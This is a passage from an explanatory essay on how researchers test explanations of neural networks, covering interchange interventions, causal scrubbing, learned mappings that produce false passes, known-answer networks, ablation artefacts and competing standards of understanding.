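With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in the source value of the "*a* or *b*" neuron changes it from 0 to 1. Program 1 predicts that the output will become 1, and it does. Swapping in the source value of the "*a* but not *b*" neuron also changes it from 0 to 1. Program 2 predicts an output of 1, but the output stays 0 because it doesn't depend on that neuron. This one swap is enough to reject program 2, so the test rules out steps that a network represents but doesn't use.

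Swapping in a value from another input can also reveal backups that ablation misses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, along two routes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either route carries a 1. Setting either route alone to zero never changes the output, so an explanation that mentions only B passes an ablation test. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to the value it has when the input is 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it fails. The right swap is easy to find in this small example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which swaps will distinguish between rival explanations.

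Passing also doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs on their XOR network and found 159 ways to line them up with its neurons that passed every swap, including at least one for each program. So many can pass because the neurons take a range of values, and a researcher chooses which ranges count as 0 and which as 1. The test also covers only explanations that someone has proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss the structure that is there.

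### When the mapping does the work

In larger networks, a step such as "*a* or *b*" is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that re-expresses a layer's numbers so that some of the new numbers stand for the step. They swap those numbers between inputs and convert the result back.

This can produce false passes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can fit any program to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A powerful enough mapping can then itself compute what each swap should do.

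They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed program had one internal step, which recorded the order of the names. With a complex mapping, the program passed 100% of the swaps on language models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the mapping must have learned to do it.

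Sutter and colleagues found one useful warning sign, which was that the mapping scored low on names it hadn't been trained on. Linear mappings, which only form weighted sums, gave more believable results. For the largest model tested, they scored nearly perfectly only once the model had been fully trained. But the researchers know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. They could miss a step that the network uses if they set the limit too strictly, or find steps that aren't there if they set it too loosely.

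For now, there is a practical case for linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding such a step in a form that linear mappings can't find, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. A related problem arose in concept bottlenecks, whose scores carried more information than their names suggested.

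### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test the steps that an explanation mentions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests the claim that everything else is irrelevant. Every explanation implies which internal values can change without affecting the behaviour. If an explanation leaves a neuron out, replacing that neuron's value with its value from any other input should not affect the behaviour. If a neuron is supposed to hold only "*a* or *b*", the replacement should work when it comes from any input where "*a* or *b*" has the same truth value. The researchers make all these replacements at once, choosing the other inputs at random, and check how well the network still performs.

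On the four-neuron XOR network, program 1 passes the scrubbing test. The two neurons it leaves out have no effect on the output, and the replacements for the other two always have the right values. Program 2 fails because it treats the "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" neurons as irrelevant. Scrubbing therefore gives them random values, so the output no longer depends on the input and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

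An incomplete explanation gets a score in between. Suppose somebody has found the "*a* or *b*" neuron and believes nothing else matters. Scrubbing then takes the "*a* and *b*" neuron's value from a random input, so it is 1 a quarter of the time. The network always gets (0, 0) right, gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) right three quarters of the time, and gets (1, 1) right a quarter of the time, for an average of 69%. Swapping only the "*a* or *b*" neuron's value and leaving the rest of the network as it was would not have shown that something was missing.

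Causal scrubbing does not penalise vague explanations. Suppose the explanation is only that all four neurons matter and that each depends on both inputs. Every replacement then has to come from an identical input, so accuracy stays at 100%. A good score shows that an explanation hasn't left out anything important, but a person still has to judge whether it explains anything.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model's induction behaviour and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant said these results fitted the low guess for induction heads.

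### Networks with known answers

The tests also need checking, which researchers can do on networks whose computation they already know. They can set such a network's weights by hand or train it so that swaps have the effects a chosen program predicts, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

Makou and colleagues used this kind of check to support their finding that different circuits can do the same thing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. The same methods had shown no real difference between the circuits for common and rare tokens. Because they did show one here, it is less likely that they can't detect differences, although they could still miss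 very small ones.

An untrained network is another useful check because there is nothing in it to explain. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

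In the paper's example, a simple classifier could use the activity of any layer of the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This doesn't show that BERT computes the mood of a review, because classifiers trained on the activity of copies of BERT with random weights did so well that none of the trained model's layers was reliably better. Some of the information about mood is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

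Checks like these rule out methods that find explanations everywhere, and methods that miss a computation known to be there. They don't guarantee that a method will work on ordinary networks, which may be much less tidy. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six circuits from earlier research preserve a behaviour, contain all of it and have no unnecessary parts. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind.

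Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, shows why it helps to use both kinds of known answer. He developed a way to map how groups of neurons affect one another and tried it on two tiny handcrafted networks, where it recovered the pathways he had designed. Trained networks of the same size gave much more complicated maps, but networks with random weights gave maps about as complicated, so the complexity alone was not evidence of learned structure.

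### Failing despite understanding

A rebuilt network can also do badly even if the explanation of the replaced part is right. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda argued that some of the performance lost in these tests comes from "clumsiness in our ablations", which disturb the rest of the network. For example, setting a part's output to its average can change the overall scale of the signal. One attention head may also partly cancel another, so that replacing the first leaves the second too strong.

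The sceptics, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, replied that the simplest reason for the lost performance is that the explanation is wrong in some important way. If a neuron's real output differs from what an explanation predicts, the network may well be using the difference.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives each side some support. Yavuz gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about a different city also did almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they apparently held no information about the city. Zeroing them did damage because it removed a constant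 that the rest of the model relied on.

On a different task, which needed two facts in a row, Yavuz found no such contrast. Zeroing the chosen neurons did about as much harm as giving them values from another question. The sceptics' reading fits better there, because the neurons did carry information specific to the question.

The capital-city result also shows how the same problem can produce a false pass. Someone could replace the 12 neurons with 12 constants and undo close to 100% of the damage from zeroing them, although the constants don't explain how the model produces "Paris" as the capital of France.

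Some methods can reduce the problem. Yavuz recommends comparing any ablation with values taken from other inputs. Bleher goes further and changes the input gradually until the chosen neurons stop activating, so the network is always in a state that some input could produce. So far he has tried this only on very small networks. In the dialogue, one participant was open in theory to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or to adding a fitted linear step on top of it.

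Refitting is fair when it only corrects a mismatch in conventions. Suppose a programmer understands the HOG detector perfectly but lists the nine gradient directions in the opposite order. The trained weights will multiply the wrong measurements, and the detector will fail completely. If the programmer retrains the linear classifier, the detector will work exactly as well as before, because the order makes no difference to training. But a more powerful refitted part can also make up for a real mistake. For example, a deep network trained on top of a bad description might do very well by ignoring it.

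Refitting wouldn't help an explanation that gets the main idea right but leaves out many small details, such as the handwritten curve detectors, which handled colour and texture poorly. Whether this counts as a false fail depends on what somebody wants to know. The description is good enough to explain what the neurons are for, but it leaves out the details needed to predict how the network will treat a striped, colourful curve.

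In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued instead that understanding a network may mean knowing its architecture, the objective it was trained for and the learning rule that adjusted its weights. These fit into a short program, while the trained weights reflect the details of a huge number of images. On this view, a readable account of the weights may be the wrong thing to ask for, and failing to rebuild them by hand shows very little about whether we understand the network.

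This kind of knowledge is useful. It can explain, for instance, why a network that has to recognise objects anywhere in a picture uses the same filters at every position. It also passes a sort of rebuild test, since anyone with the program and the training images can train another network that scores about as well. But the Toronto team had all this knowledge about AlexNet in 2012, and nobody could deduce from it which features the network would learn. People noticed high-low frequency detectors only after years of looking inside networks. Knowing the learning rule also won't tell us whether a particular trained model relies on a blurred background or misbehaves in rare situations.

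### What counts as understanding

Rebuilding a network is only one possible way to show understanding of it. Others include predicting what it will do in new cases, changing its behaviour on purpose, and describing it much more briefly than its weights do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* brings these together by treating an explanation as a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about the original. Before judging an explanation, researchers should state which questions it has to answer, what form it may take and how they will score mistakes.

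On this view, it may not matter that a network has many valid explanations. Physicists use two versions of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability might also accept more than one explanation. This works only while the explanations make the same predictions in the cases people care about. Friedman's simplified models matched the originals on familiar brackets but diverged from them on unfamiliar ones.

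A correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a matching rebuild, provided that a person makes the prediction from the description before seeing the result. Researchers studying sparse language models did this when they predicted that long nested lists would confuse their model. But someone may correctly predict one striking error and still not know what the model will do with most inputs.

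Yavuz could control language models' answers without knowing exactly what the changed neurons represented, so a successful intervention is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Three small models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying in the values that 12 neurons had on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" could make a model prefer Simba instead. Across all the questions, this kind of change worked in 28 of 32 cases, and changing random neurons never had the same effect. But in 17 of the 28, either of two separate subsets of the 12 neurons was enough. Copying values from an unrelated question also did a lot of damage, so part of the effect was simple disruption.

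Compression also shows understanding only if a person can follow the shorter description. A zipped file is shorter than the original but no easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts. Even a heavily compressed description can therefore be far too long for a person to follow.

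Hand-engineered features did well by most of these standards, but the recognisers built on them did not. HOG shows the difference.

| Standard | The HOG measurements | The trained HOG detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Yes, from about a page of code | Only by copying its 3,781 fitted numbers or training it again |
| Predicting new cases | General properties, such as the effect of a shadow | Mostly by running it |
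| Intervening | Yes, since each step has a known purpose | Yes, since each measurement adds a known amount to the score |
| Compressing | Yes, one short formula covers every image | Roughly, as a drawing of a person's outline |

The detector does best on intervention because its classifier is linear, whereas in a deep network the effect of a change depends on what else is active.

The HOG measurements pass the rebuild test perfectly, but only because people wrote the description first and then the program from it, which makes them a useful check on the test. Anyone could reproduce HOG's numbers exactly from 2005 on, but the reason a good detector detected a car in a patch of sea became clear only years later, from pictures made by Vondrick and colleagues. People who could rebuild every step of the calculation still had things to learn about what it did to real photographs.
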